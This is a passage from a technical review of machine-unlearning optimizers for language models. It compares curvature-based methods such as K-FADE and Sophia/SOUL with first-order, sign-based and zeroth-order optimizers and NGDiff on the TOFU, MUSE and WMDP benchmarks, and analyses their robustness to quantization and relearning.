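In another experiment, McKinney and colleagues changed only the data used to fit the EK-FAC matrix, adding the forget set to the retain set. The steps then generally did more damage to retained behaviour for the same forgetting. A plausible reason is that forget data has high curvature along the directions that change the forget answers, so including it makes the method avoid the movements it needs. The result suggests that K-FADE's advantage doesn't come only from its normalized step length, because the choice of data would then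 hardly matter. SOUL probably squares the gradient of the combined loss, so it may have the same weakness.

Xiao and colleagues ran a complementary test with many first-order steps. Their method, CurvDelta, fits K-FAC once to retain data at the original weights, finds the directions with the highest curvature, and blocks any change along them. An ordinary optimizer then minimizes the forgetting loss in the remaining space. As controls, they built one space of the same size from random directions and another from high-curvature directions, and they ran all three spaces at several learning rates. The task was the 10 percent TOFU set on a Llama model with 3 billion weights, using SimNPO, a simplified NPO that needs no reference model.

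In the low-curvature space, higher learning rates produced more forgetting and utility held steady. In the two control spaces, utility had dropped at the highest rate, and forgetting was still weaker than in the low-curvature space. Limiting the number of trainable directions could protect a model by itself, a possibility that the SIMU experiments left open. The random control tests this because it has the same number of directions as the low-curvature space.

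The benchmark results are more mixed. After forgetting 10 percent of TOFU, an 8-billion-weight model had a utility of 63.2 out of 100 with CurvDelta and 38.9 with unrestricted fine-tuning, while the retrained model had 64.6. CurvDelta and unrestricted fine-tuning had similar forget quality, with p-values of roughly 0.08 and 0.04. On the Harry Potter version of MUSE, however, CurvDelta scored 55.8 for retained knowledge, while three of the low-rank methods scored between 57.6 and 59.0 and the retrained model scored 68.6.

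*CrispEdit* (2026), a method for editing individual facts in a model, also uses K-FAC to find low-curvature directions, but it projects the gradient onto them before passing it to the optimizer. Adam then divides each coordinate by a different number, which moves the step back out of the low-curvature space. In another ablation, Xiao and colleagues compared this approach with projecting the weight change itself. Projecting the weight change gave higher forget quality and utility across learning rates. An adaptive first-order optimizer can therefore undo part of the benefit of using curvature.

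Low-curvature directions may suit this task partly because of how models store facts. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) also measures curvature with K-FAC, and finds that removing a model's low-curvature directions impairs factual recall and arithmetic but leaves logical reasoning largely intact. Dividing by curvature pushes a step into those same directions, so it would tend to remove facts and spare general skills. It might also remove facts and arithmetic that should be kept, if the retain set contains too few examples of them.

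### What one plain gradient step leaves out

Even if the identity curve is very poor, first-order optimizers might still match K-FADE. A single identity step is gradient ascent without a retain loss, so it uses no retain data, whereas K-FADE uses the whole retain set through its matrix. Gu and colleagues' comparison with gradient ascent had the same imbalance.

GradDiff does use the retain set, and in a simple case it finds the curvature direction without computing a curvature matrix. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, prove this for linear regression. Suppose that GradDiff runs until it reaches the minimum of $R(\theta) - \rho F(\theta)$, where $R$ is the retain loss with a small penalty on the weights, $F$ is the forget loss, and $\rho$ is the weight on forgetting. At that point the two gradients balance, so $\nabla R = \rho\nabla F$. Let $\theta_r$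 be the retrained model and $H_r$ the Hessian of $R$. Near $\theta_r$, the retain gradient is $H_r(\theta - \theta_r)$, which gives

$$\theta - \theta_r \approx \rho\, H_r^{-1}\, \nabla F(\theta_r)$$

for small $\rho$. This is a Gauss-Newton step on the forget loss, starting from the retrained model. Zhao and colleagues show that pure gradient ascent lacks the inverse retain Hessian, while a local version of NPO with a retain loss includes it.

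The first numerical example shows how this happens. It starts at $\delta = 0$ and takes gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.01 on the predicted output change minus the predicted forgetting, $\tfrac12\delta^\top G\,\delta - g^\top\delta$.

| Gradient steps | Position | Output change, relative to Gauss-Newton at equal forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(0.01,\ 0.01)$ | 25.5 times |
| 10 | $(0.01,\ 0.096)$ | 1.7 times |
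| 100 | $(0.01,\ 0.63)$ | almost equal |

The first step is a plain gradient step and does just as much damage to performance on the retain set. After that, the retain term holds the sensitive weight in place while the other weight keeps moving. A first-order optimizer can therefore get the benefit of curvature by taking repeated steps, provided that its loss includes the retain set.

How far this carries over to language models is uncertain. The theorem concerns a run that has converged, and GradDiff on a language model usually has no minimum to converge to. Each GradDiff step also estimates the retain gradient from a small batch, whereas K-FADE's matrix summarizes the entire retain set. Plain gradient descent also needs a great many steps along very flat directions. Still, the theorem does mean that a fair comparison for K-FADE is a well-tuned GradDiff or NPO run of reasonable length, with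 the retain-set KL divergence measured for both. The Phi-1.5 ablation doesn't include such a comparison.

### One step on TOFU, and SOUL measured again

The main TOFU experiments also use a single step, with K-FAC and the ordinary training loss as the forget loss. They are evidence about the value of curvature but not about the effect of repeating the step.

K-FADE reached a forget quality of 0.85 in a single step on a forget set of the same size, so a static update can be enough to unlearn, given a better curvature matrix or a longer step. This counts against Jia and colleagues' claim that a static update lacks the power to do so.

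McKinney and colleagues also ran SOUL themselves on the 10 percent forget set:

| Method | Forget quality | Model utility |
|---|---|---|
| SOUL | $5.56 \times 10^{-14}$ | 0.58 |
| K-FADE, one step | 0.85 | 0.57 |

The K-FADE and SOUL models were almost equally useful, but only K-FADE's had truth ratios similar to those of the retrained model. SOUL's result looks far worse than the near-perfect score that Jia and colleagues published because their score doesn't compare the model with a retrained one. SOUL probably forgot too much here rather than too little, since it answered the sampled forget questions with strings of Cyrillic and other non-Latin characters.

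The comparison favours K-FADE, however. McKinney and colleagues ran SOUL with its published default settings, which exist only for the 10 percent set and which Jia and colleagues had no reason to tune for the official forget quality. For K-FADE, McKinney and colleagues tried step sizes from 0.0025 to 0.011, which gave it a much better chance of hitting the peak in TOFU's p-value. A shorter SOUL run, or one with a lower learning rate, might have scored many orders of magnitude higher. The figures show that SOUL as published misses TOFU's target, but not which optimizer is better.

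SimNPO is a stronger first-order baseline on this benchmark. K-FADE beat it on forget quality at 10 percent, with comparable utility. SimNPO, too, ran with default settings.

A forget quality of 0.85 doesn't mean the model behaves like a retrained one. The p-value depends on how probable the model finds a few fixed answers, and a model can match the retrained one on those probabilities while writing nonsense. After K-FADE had removed the 5 percent set, McKinney and colleagues asked the model for the name of an invented geology author and got a fluent wrong answer, much as they did from the retrained model. When they asked which genre an author called Hina Ameen writes in, the K-FADE model repeated variations on her first name, while the retrained model answered "horror" in a normal sentence. SimNPO's answers were generally the most fluent.

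Fitting EK-FAC to the whole retain set took about as long as retraining on it, which removes most of the practical benefit on a benchmark this small. K-FAC was faster, and so was EK-FAC with 900 samples, which took about as long as ten epochs of SimNPO and lost little quality. Once the factors are computed, trying another step size or damping value takes almost no extra time.

### Eight steps on WMDP

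K-FADE takes more than one step only on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. McKinney and colleagues applied it to Zephyr-7B, a chat model, and refitted EK-FAC before each step. They used four steps to remove biology knowledge and four to remove cybersecurity knowledge, with 2,500 forget sequences per step. The retain data was 4,000 Wikipedia passages of 512 tokens each, about two million tokens in all. For the cybersecurity steps, they added another 4,000 harmless passages on computing. They changed only the MLP weights in layers 3 to 6.

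For these runs, McKinney and colleagues replaced the usual forget loss with the negative margin, $\log\frac{1-p}{p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct next token. The usual loss has almost no slope when $p$ is close to 1, so the tokens to which the model gives the highest probability contribute least to the first steps. The slope of the negative margin with respect to the correct token's score is always the same size. They found that the negative margin worked better, especially over many steps.

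The baselines were RMU and ELM. ELM trains the model to give harmless, fluent replies on the forget topics. MT-Bench uses GPT-4 to grade a model's writing out of 10. The last column is the average KL divergence per token from the original model over 30,000 instructions from the Alpaca dataset. K-FADE's matrices were not computed from this data.

| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench | KL divergence |
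|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.3% | 44.7% | 58.4% | 7.20 | 0 |
| ELM | 29.8% | 27.3% | 56.7% | 6.86 | 0.067 |
| RMU | 30.4% | 27.1% | 57.5% | 6.71 | 0.053 |
| K-FADE | 30.1% | 27.7% | 57.2% | 6.91 | 0.029 |

All three methods reduced accuracy on the hazardous questions to near chance, and their MMLU scores differ little. As expected from its derivation, K-FADE changed the model's other behaviour least, with a KL divergence a little over half of RMU's.

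Some answers were badly damaged, which the average does not show. The K-FADE model answered an ordinary biology question, how a virus enters a host cell, with a string of brackets and the syllable "Ant". Its worst failures were in virology, cell biology and genetics. RMU failed similarly on questions about diseases such as smallpox and Ebola.

These results are weak evidence about curvature versus step size, because RMU and ELM differ from K-FADE in loss as well as optimizer. McKinney and colleagues used published checkpoints for both and didn't run AdamW on the margin loss. They also show no WMDP run with fewer steps, or with one matrix reused for every step, so it isn't clear what repetition and refitting added. In a footnote, they mention preliminary WMDP tests of their own version of SOUL, which lost significantly more MMLU accuracy than the other baselines at the same level of biology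 forgetting, but they give no figures or settings.

None of the three methods withstood further training. McKinney and colleagues fine-tuned each unlearned model for 200 steps with AdamW, and nearly all of the lost biology accuracy came back. Wikipedia text alone restored the RMU and ELM models. K-FADE's model was more resistant to Wikipedia text, but harmless biology papers restored it too. A model's developer can partly reverse this recovery by storing the difference between the unlearned and original weights and adding it again after fine-tuning. This lowered biology accuracy even in models that had trained on the forget set, and it worked better with K-FADE's weight change than with the baselines'. It does not protect against an attacker who has the weights.

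## Sophia against Adam, sign-based and gradient-free optimizers

McKinney and colleagues gave K-FADE better and worse curvature matrices and measured the difference. *Downgrade to Upgrade* (Lang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead compares Sophia with optimizers that use less information. One of them is a version of Adam that takes only sign steps, which is close to the control missing from the SOUL experiments. The paper, which Jia co-wrote, comes from the laboratory that proposed SOUL and is mainly about whether forgetting survives later changes to the weights.

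### Ranking optimizers by the information they use

Lang and colleagues assign each optimizer a "grade" according to how much information about the loss it uses:

| Grade | Optimizers | Information used |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order | Sophia | gradient and a curvature estimate |
| First-order | Adam | gradient |
| First-order, compressed | 8-bit Adam, signAdam, signSGD | gradient in few bits |
| Zeroth-order | AdaZO | values of the loss only |

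They describe the compressed optimizers with one formula:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, Q(m_t; N).$$

Here $m_t$ is the direction in which the uncompressed optimizer would step, and $Q$ rounds each of its entries to $N$ bits. With eight bits, each entry can take 256 values, so 8-bit Adam stays close to ordinary Adam. With one bit, only the sign is left. SignSGD takes the sign of the current gradient, and signAdam takes the sign of Adam's direction.

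Adam divides its averaged gradient by a positive number, which doesn't change the sign. A signAdam step therefore uses only the sign of the averaged gradient, as does a Sophia step when every weight is at the cap. If Lang and colleagues used SOUL's constants, their Sophia belongs much closer to signAdam than to the top of the table.

Zeroth-order optimizers never compute a gradient. They move all the weights slightly in a random direction $u$, measure the loss, do the same in the opposite direction, and use the difference to estimate the slope along $u$. Averaging over $q$ random directions gives

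$$\hat\nabla f(\theta) = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q} \frac{f(\theta + \mu u_i) - f(\theta - \mu u_i)}{2\mu}\, u_i,$$

where $\mu$ is the size of the trial movement. Up to a constant factor, this estimate is on average the gradient of a smoothed loss, which averages $f$ over small random changes to the weights. Individual estimates are extremely noisy. In a model with seven billion weights, the cosine between a random direction and the true gradient is typically about 0.00001, so nearly all of a single-direction step is random movement. AdaZO, the version that Lang and colleagues use, reduces this noise but doesn't remove it.

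### Four optimizers under NPO

Lang and colleagues ran NPO with Sophia, Adam, 8-bit Adam and signAdam on both versions of MUSE, News (BBC articles) and Books (the Harry Potter novels). They measured forgetting and retention before and after 4-bit quantization, which saves memory by storing each weight in fewer bits, here by rounding it to one of 16 values.

Before quantization, the four optimizers performed comparably on both forgetting and retention. After quantization, much of the forgotten material came back in the models trained with Adam and Sophia, and less of it in those trained with signAdam. The models trained with Sophia recovered the most.

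The paper plots the results for Sophia and 8-bit Adam but doesn't list them in its tables. The table below gives the other optimizers' scores under NPO, before and after quantization. Its columns are MUSE's scores for continuing passages from the forget set ("verbatim"), answering questions about the forget set ("knowledge") and answering questions about the retain set ("retained"). The retrained models' scores come from *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which used the same benchmark.

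| Model | News: verbatim | News: knowledge | News: retained | Books: verbatim | Books: knowledge | Books: retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 / 34.2 | 64.0 / 54.4 | 55.2 / 48.2 | 99.8 / 85.3 | 59.4 / 36.8 | 66.9 / 50.5 |
| Retrained | 20.8 / 18.5 | 33.1 / 36.0 | 55.0 / 46.5 | 14.3 / 13.6 | 28.9 / 24.1 | 74.5 / 62.0 |
| Adam | 0.9 / 34.0 | 48.2 / 50.0 | 43.4 / 47.0 | 0 / 48.5 | 0 / 34.8 | 53.7 / 51.0 |
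| signSGD | 2.7 / 29.4 | 43.5 / 47.5 | 37.4 / 46.0 | 0 / 15.6 | 0 / 20.6 | 44.5 / 42.0 |
| signAdam | 0.7 / 14.4 | 45.6 / 35.3 | 42.3 / 41.4 | 0 / 30.7 | 0 / 25.8 | 35.9 / 52.5 |
| Zeroth-order | 21.3 / 17.3 | 39.2 / 26.3 | 41.2 / 29.0 | 20.7 / 16.2 | 23.9 / 16.4 | 36.6 / 21.1 |
| Hybrid | 8.9 / 8.4 | 35.9 / 32.0 | 38.9 / 34.0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 54.8 / 38.5 |

On News, Adam and signAdam were about equal before quantization. "Comparable" overstates their similarity on Books, where both had removed everything the forgetting scores can detect but signAdam retained much less, at 35.9 against Adam's 53.7.

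Sophia's last place also means little on News. After quantization, Adam's verbatim score is 34.0, almost the same as the quantized original model's 34.2. Quantization has already undone nearly all of Adam's verbatim forgetting, so Sophia can't do much worse. On Books, Adam's 48.5 is far below the original's 85.3, so a real difference between the two optimizers is possible there.

### What the tie implies

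If a sign-only optimizer forgets and retains as well as Sophia, the result doesn't require curvature information. This inference looks sound for NPO on News, but Adam matched Sophia there too, so Sophia had no advantage to explain. SOUL's NPO runs on TOFU also ended in a tie on forget accuracy. SOUL's large gain came with GradDiff, and Lang and colleagues didn't run Sophia with that loss.

They did run signAdam with GradDiff, and it forgot slightly more than Adam and retained less on both datasets. On Books, the knowledge score was 0.5 with signAdam and 5.9 with Adam, and the retention scores were 25.3 and 46.0. On News, the knowledge score was 27.3 with signAdam and 30.9 with Adam, and the retention scores were 35.8 and 46.0. SOUL's switch from AdamW to Sophia under GradDiff also increased forgetting and reduced retention, though the increase in forgetting was far larger. This suggests that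 sign steps alone can produce at least part of SOUL's pattern, but measuring how much would require running Sophia on the same task.

The team searched learning rates between $5 \times 10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$ for Adam, its compressed versions and a smoothed first-order method. On Books, they also searched retain weights of 1, 10, 20 and 50. They give no learning rate, clipping constants or search range for Sophia, so its poor results after quantization could come from a low learning rate, and readers can't tell how often its curvature estimate determined the size of a step. The paper also reports no repeated seeds.

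Sophia doesn't appear again after this comparison, so there are no results for it in the relearning tests, the interpolation test, the WMDP and TOFU experiments, or the tables of general ability and running time. It is the only second-order optimizer in the paper, so the claim that second-order unlearning is more fragile is based on one optimizer with one loss.

### Interpolating between the solutions

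Lang and colleagues also tested whether different optimizers lead to similar models. They took the weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ of two unlearned models and scored the mixtures

$$\theta(\alpha) = \alpha\,\theta_1 + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_2$$

for values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If the scores stay steady all the way, they count the two models as connected and infer that both lie in the same basin, or low region, of the loss. The signSGD and signAdam models connected to Adam's, while the zeroth-order model didn't.

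The results for the sign-based optimizers support the view that sign steps and Adam steps do much the same thing. Including Sophia in the test would have made the results more useful, since a connection between Sophia and signAdam would be evidence that the two follow similar paths.

The zeroth-order result is weaker evidence of a separate basin. On Books, the verbatim score is 20.7 for the zeroth-order model and 0 for Adam's, so the score must change somewhere on the line between the two models even if no barrier separates them. The halfway model also contains only half of each optimizer's weight change. If the two changes have little in common, forgotten material could return simply because the halfway model is closer to the original. Adam and signAdam probably change the weights in similar directions, so their halves add up to nearly a full update.

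### Robustness and the hybrid optimizer

Zeroth-order unlearning was weaker at first but withstood quantization and relearning well. After quantization, its verbatim score on Books was 16.2, against 48.5 for Adam. It also had the lowest forgetting scores on MUSE after 100 steps of relearning (fine-tuning the unlearned model on part of the forget set). SignAdam and signSGD only occasionally beat Adam in the relearning test.

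Some of this apparent robustness is general damage, because a model that answers every question worse will also answer questions about the forget set worse. Quantization lowered the zeroth-order model's retention on Books by 42 percent, from 36.6 to 21.1, compared with only 25 percent for the original model.

To combine strong forgetting with robustness, Lang and colleagues built a hybrid that alternates equally long blocks of Adam and zeroth-order steps and always finishes with a zeroth-order block. On Books with NPO, all its forgetting scores were zero before and after quantization. It retained slightly more than Adam before quantization but considerably less afterwards. In the conference version, Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also varied the schedule. Switching every 5, 20 or 100 steps made little difference, but giving Adam twice as many steps as the zeroth-order optimizer reduced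 robustness.

However, the retrained Books model has a verbatim score of 14.3 and a knowledge score of 28.9, not zero. The same problem appears on TOFU, where the hybrid's word overlap with the forget answers was 1.8, against 39.9 for the retrained model. The zeroth-order optimizer scored 41.7, which the paper treats as weaker unlearning although it is the closest to the retrained model. The hybrid did have the best utility, at 61.5, almost the same as the retrained model's 61.3 and well above Adam's 53.2.

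The hybrid and zeroth-order runs also had more generous settings. Their learning rates ranged from $10^{-5}$, the top of Adam's range, to $5 \times 10^{-5}$. On WMDP, they took 400 steps while the first-order optimizers took 150. On TOFU, they used tuned learning rates while Adam used a fixed rate of $10^{-5}$.

### Noise tolerance or distance

Lang and colleagues attribute the differences to noise tolerance, arguing that an optimizer that works with crude gradients settles in regions of the loss that are harder to disturb. For the compressed optimizers, they add that rounding acts as a "denoiser" that maps slightly changed weights to the same values. But those optimizers round the update and leave the weights in full precision, so their rounding can't cancel a later change to the weights. The interpolation test doesn't fit the explanation well either, because it places signAdam and signSGD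 in the same basin as Adam, yet both usually survived quantization better.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. Quantization to $N$ bits rounds each weight to a multiple of

$$\Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}},$$

where the maximum is over a group of weights. If unlearning has moved a weight only a little, the old and new values often round to the same number, and the quantized model ends up close to the quantized original. *QUAIL* (2026) gives the same account, and notes that a change below $\Delta/2$ has a significant chance of disappearing.

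For example, if the largest weight in a group is 0.08, the spacing is 0.01 at four bits. A weight that has moved by 0.0001 has about a 1 percent chance of rounding to a different value, and one that has moved by 0.001 has about a 10 percent chance. At eight bits the spacing is 16 times finer, so the smaller change has a 16 percent chance. (A weight that does cross a boundary jumps by the full spacing, so quantization turns the update into a noisy version of itself and doesn't simply delete it. The share of weights that cross is therefore only a rough guide to how much forgetting survives.)

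Two results from Zhang, Wang and colleagues support this explanation. On Books, an NPO model with a retain loss had a verbatim score of 0.4 in full precision, 0.9 at eight bits and 66.0 at four. When they raised the learning rate to between $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and $2 \times 10^{-4}$ and updated only the parts of the network with the largest forget gradients, the 4-bit score fell to 0, while retention at four bits fell from 53.2 to 43.2. Because they changed the set of trained weights along with the learning rate, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of distance, but the lower score didn't require a change of optimizer grade.

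Their score of 66.0 is also 17.5 points worse than the 48.5 that Lang and colleagues got from Adam with NPO on the same data. This difference is about as large as the gap between Adam and signAdam, so settings other than the optimizer's grade can apparently matter just as much.

Distance also makes a prediction about the two sign-based optimizers. Like Sophia's capped steps, signAdam's steps carry a noisy weight about three and a half times as far as Adam's at the same learning rate. SignSGD doesn't average its gradients, so its successive signs agree less often and it moves such a weight only about as far as Adam does. If distance decides what survives quantization, signAdam should be the most robust and signSGD should resemble Adam. The verbatim scores after quantization partly bear this out:

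| Loss and data | Adam | signSGD | signAdam |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO, News | 34.0 | 29.4 | 14.4 |
| GradDiff, News | 26.2 | 27.2 | 11.8 |
| GradDiff, Books | 60.5 | 36.5 | 23.9 |
| NPO, Books | 48.5 | 15.6 | 30.7 |

Both News rows fit the prediction. In the third row signAdam is best, as expected, but signSGD does much better than Adam. The last row contradicts the prediction, since signSGD is the most robust. Each optimizer had its own tuned learning rate and retain weight, which could explain either the exceptions or the agreement.

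The zeroth-order and hybrid results also fit this explanation. If AdaZO scales its steps as Adam does, a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ would move a noisy weight five times as far as Adam's highest rate would over the same number of steps. The hybrid's Adam steps may also have used a rate of up to $5 \times 10^{-5}$, since the paper lists only one range for the whole method. Running Adam alone at that rate for 1,000 steps would have been a natural control. Another would be to add random noise of the same length to Adam's finished model.

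Sophia's result is harder to explain. If nearly all its steps had been sign steps at signAdam's learning rate, it should have been about as robust as signAdam, but it was less robust than Adam. A lower learning rate would explain the difference. So would SOUL's floor of $10^{-5}$, since many of Sophia's steps could have shrunk as NPO's gradients faded, while signAdam kept moving every weight by the full $\eta$. In either case, Sophia wasn't equivalent to signAdam in this experiment, even though the two scored about the same before quantization. Lang and colleagues don't report how far any optimizer moved the weights, so distance remains the simpler explanation but hasn't been established.

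The distance that unlearning moves a model's weights explains relearning less well. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, measured this distance in 30 models and how much forgotten material came back after further training. Models whose weights had moved farther recovered only slightly less, with a rank correlation of −0.36, or −0.10 without the models made with the paper's own pruning method. On a Llama model with 1 billion weights, NPO and RMU had moved the weights almost equally far, by 0.75 and 0.77. Yet the average memorization score after relearning rose from 0.13 to 0.25 for NPO and from 0.11 to 0.53 for RMU.

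Chen and colleagues argue that which weights move matters more. Fine-tuning barely changes a weight whose input is inactive on the fine-tuning data, so forgetting stored in such weights can survive training on the retain set. They didn't compare optimizers or test quantization, but their result may help explain why forgetting with signAdam survived quantization better than forgetting with Adam but resisted relearning little better. Longer steps can move weights past a rounding boundary without changing which weights store the forgetting.

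## Controlling the step size without a curvature matrix

When Lang and colleagues switched optimizers, the step length changed along with everything else. Another approach is to keep a first-order direction and adjust only how far the model moves along it. Normalized gradient difference (NGDiff) comes close to this. Its learning rate depends on the curvature of the retain loss, but only through a single number, which affects the length of the step and not its direction.

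### Normalizing the two gradients

GradDiff adds the forget and retain gradients with fixed weights, so the larger gradient dominates the step. The balance also shifts during a run, because the forget gradient usually grows as the model gets worse at predicting the forget answers.

Bu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning as multi-task optimization*, divide each gradient by its own length first. (The conference version is Jin, Bu and colleagues (2025).) With $g_r$ and $g_f$ for the gradients of the ordinary training loss on the retain and forget sets, the weights move by $-\eta g$, where

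$$g = \frac{g_r}{\|g_r\|} - \frac{g_f}{\|g_f\|}.$$

Let $\varphi$ be the angle between the two gradients. Then

$$g_r^\top g = \|g_r\|(1 - \cos\varphi), \qquad g_f^\top g = -\|g_f\|(1 - \cos\varphi).$$

Because the first product is never negative and the second is never positive, a short enough step lowers the retain loss and raises the forget loss, unless the gradients point in exactly the same direction, in which case $g$ is zero. The length of $g$ is $\sqrt{2 - 2\cos\varphi}$, which is at most 2 however long the original gradients are.

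If the forget gradient is ten times as long as the retain gradient, it contributes ten times as much to an equally weighted GradDiff step, while the two contribute equally to an NGDiff step. Multiplying GradDiff's retain term by ten would give the same direction as NGDiff, but only until the ratio of the gradients' lengths changes, whereas NGDiff recalculates that ratio at every step.

### A learning rate from three loss values

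Along the direction $g$, the retain loss is approximately a parabola:

$$L_r(\theta - \eta g) \approx L_r(\theta) - \eta\, g_r^\top g + \tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^\top H_r\, g,$$

where $H_r$ is the Hessian of the retain loss. NGDiff sets the learning rate to the bottom of this parabola,

$$\eta^* = \frac{g_r^\top g}{g^\top H_r\, g}.$$

The denominator is the curvature along the update direction, so the automatic rate uses second-order information without requiring the Hessian or a Hessian-vector product. Every ten steps, the algorithm measures the retain loss at the current weights, then one trial step forwards and one trial step backwards from them, and fits a parabola to the three values. If the trial rate is 0.0001 and the losses are 0.1000, 0.0985 and 0.1025, the parabola's lowest point is two trial steps forwards, so the new rate is 0.0002. The two extra loss evaluations add less than 10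 percent to the running time.

The automatic rate is a single number, so it can't adjust the step separately for each weight as a curvature matrix can. In the K-FADE example with curvatures of 100 and 1, the direction $(1, 1)$ has a curvature of 101, nearly all of it from the first weight. The automatic rate would shorten the step for both weights, whereas even a diagonal matrix would shorten it only for the first.

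The rate also depends on the length of the retain gradient, which scales the rate's numerator proportionally. If the angle and the curvature stay the same, doubling that length doubles the rate. On TOFU with Phi-1.5, the rate rose from $5 \times 10^{-5}$ to about $2 \times 10^{-4}$ during the run. Lower curvature could explain the rise, but so could growing damage to the retain set, which can lengthen the retain gradient.

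Although the published algorithm takes plain gradient steps, Bu and colleagues list Adam as the optimizer for unlearning, and the learning rates fit Adam much better. At a rate of $10^{-4}$, a plain NGDiff step moves a model of 1.3 billion weights by at most 0.0002 in total, while Adam can move it by about 3.6. However, Adam divides each coordinate by a different number, which changes the step's direction, so the guarantee about the two losses no longer holds exactly.

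### What the normalization and the automatic rate each add

The main experiments use the 10 percent forget set of TOFU. Each cell below gives the word overlap (ROUGE) with the correct answers, first on the forget set and then on the retain set. GradDiff appears twice, with 90 and then 50 percent of the weight on the retain loss. LossNorm divides each loss by its current value.

| Model | GradDiff, 90% | GradDiff, 50% | LossNorm | NGDiff |
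|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 0.805 / 0.992 | 0.027 / 0.308 | 0.432 / 0.752 | 0.024 / 0.747 |
| Falcon-1B | 0.041 / 0.434 | 0.001 / 0.305 | 0.055 / 0.521 | 0.021 / 0.428 |
| GPT2-XL | 0.029 / 0.381 | 0.001 / 0.250 | 0.022 / 0.376 | 0.046 / 0.792 |
| Llama2-7B | 0.810 / 0.851 | 0.011 / 0.324 | 0.010 / 0.264 | 0.002 / 0.724 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.000 / 0.999 | 0.945 / 0.944 | 0.259 / 0.925 | 0.009 / 0.996 |

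NGDiff clearly has the best trade-off on every model except Falcon-1B, where LossNorm retains more. The baselines had fixed learning rates, chosen from only three values. GradDiff hardly changed Mistral-7B, which suggests its learning rate was too low for that model. The NPO baseline had no retain term, and its retain overlap fell to zero on Phi-1.5.

An ablation on Phi-1.5 gives every method both a fixed and an automatic rate:

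| Method | Forget overlap, fixed → automatic | Retain overlap, fixed → automatic |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff, 90% | 0.81 → 0.20 | 0.99 → 0.42 |
| GradDiff, 50% | 0.03 → 0.00 | 0.31 → 0.03 |
| LossNorm | 0.43 → 0.23 | 0.75 → 0.73 |
| NGDiff | 0.02 → 0.01 | 0.61 → 0.75 |

With fixed rates, NGDiff retains twice as much as equally weighted GradDiff for about the same forgetting. This gain comes from rebalancing the gradients, without using curvature. The automatic rate adds 0.14 to NGDiff's retain overlap but loses most of what GradDiff had retained, so choosing the rate by curvature doesn't always help. One reason may be that a GradDiff step can point in a direction that increases the retain loss, in which case the formula for $\eta^*$ gives a negative rate.

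Even NGDiff's 0.14 may not come from the curvature measurement. The automatic rate climbed to about twice the highest fixed rate in the search. A run that followed the same rising schedule without measuring curvature would have shown whether the measurement mattered.

On MUSE News, NGDiff reduced Llama2-7B's verbatim overlap from 0.561 to 0.036, while the retain score fell only from 0.646 to 0.556. Equally weighted GradDiff forgot a similar amount, but the retain score fell to 0.275. NGDiff's automatic learning rate doesn't remove the risk of overshooting, since the retain score fell almost to zero on two smaller models, from 0.372 to 0.001 on Phi-1.5 and from 0.386 to 0.025 on Falcon-1B.

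Bu and colleagues don't compare NGDiff with SOUL or any other second-order optimizer. On the same TOFU split, SOUL's GradDiff run on a Llama2-7B chat model ended with overlaps of 0.022 on the forget set and 0.596 on the retain set, while NGDiff's Llama2-7B run ended with 0.002 and 0.724. The methods can't be ranked from these figures because NGDiff trained low-rank adapters, SOUL trained the whole network, and the two runs started from different fine-tuned models. Still, the results don't suggest that this benchmark requires a curvature matrix.

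### How far the learning rate can change a ranking

In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a case where the learning rate alone determines which of two unlearning methods scores higher. They used models that answer questions about images to compare RMU with KL minimization, which raises the forget loss while keeping the model's outputs on the retain set close to the original outputs. They scored each method by average accuracy on held-out retain examples minus average accuracy on held-out forget examples.

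On LLaVA-1.5-7B with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, RMU was clearly ahead and KL minimization seemed to do nothing. At $5 \times 10^{-5}$, KL minimization did much better than RMU. A benchmark that used the same learning rate for both methods could have ranked either one first, depending on the rate.

Chew and colleagues then tuned each of nine methods separately. KL minimization ranked third on LLaVA but seventh on Qwen3-VL-8B, while RMU ranked fifth on LLaVA and fourth on Qwen3-VL-8B. GradDiff, one of the oldest methods, ranked first on LLaVA and second on Qwen3-VL-8B. The team attributes some of the sensitivity to multimodal unlearning being harder than text-only unlearning, so the same fivefold change might matter less on TOFU.

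There is also text-only evidence, though without such a clean reversal. In the NGDiff experiments on Phi-1.5, a fixed rate of $10^{-5}$ had almost no effect on the forget set, while $10^{-4}$ cut retain overlap from 100 percent to around 50. Any ranking that included NGDiff at only one of these rates would depend heavily on which rate was used.

*OpenUnlearning*, also text-only, shows that an equal tuning budget isn't enough to make a comparison fair. Dorna and colleagues chose each method's settings by forgetting and utility alone, because the privacy score requires a retrained model that a developer wouldn't have. This favoured settings that forget too much, which helps explain why GradDiff came last when the ranking included privacy. A gentler setting from the same search might have ranked higher. SimNPO ranked first of eight with privacy included and sixth without it. The published rankings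 compare selected settings, so they don't isolate the effect of the learning rate.

*UnlearningSoup* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how much tuning text-only methods need. In its example, finding a good setting took up to seven rounds, and moving to another model or dataset took another six because the old settings didn't transfer. The training loss was a poor guide because, on TOFU with a 1-billion-weight Llama model, it kept moving in one direction while the test score improved and then got worse.

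Their remedy is to mix the weights of finished models instead of training new ones. The search begins on the line between the original weights $\theta_o$ and an unlearned model $\theta_1$:

$$\theta(s) = \theta_o + s\,(\theta_1 - \theta_o), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1.$$

For every model on this line, the total weight change has the same direction as in the finished run but is smaller. The search then adds a second unlearned model. Yang and colleagues often found better models inside the triangle formed by the original and the two unlearned models than at its corners, and they report that the search reduces the computation needed to choose settings by a factor of 2.4 to 3.3.

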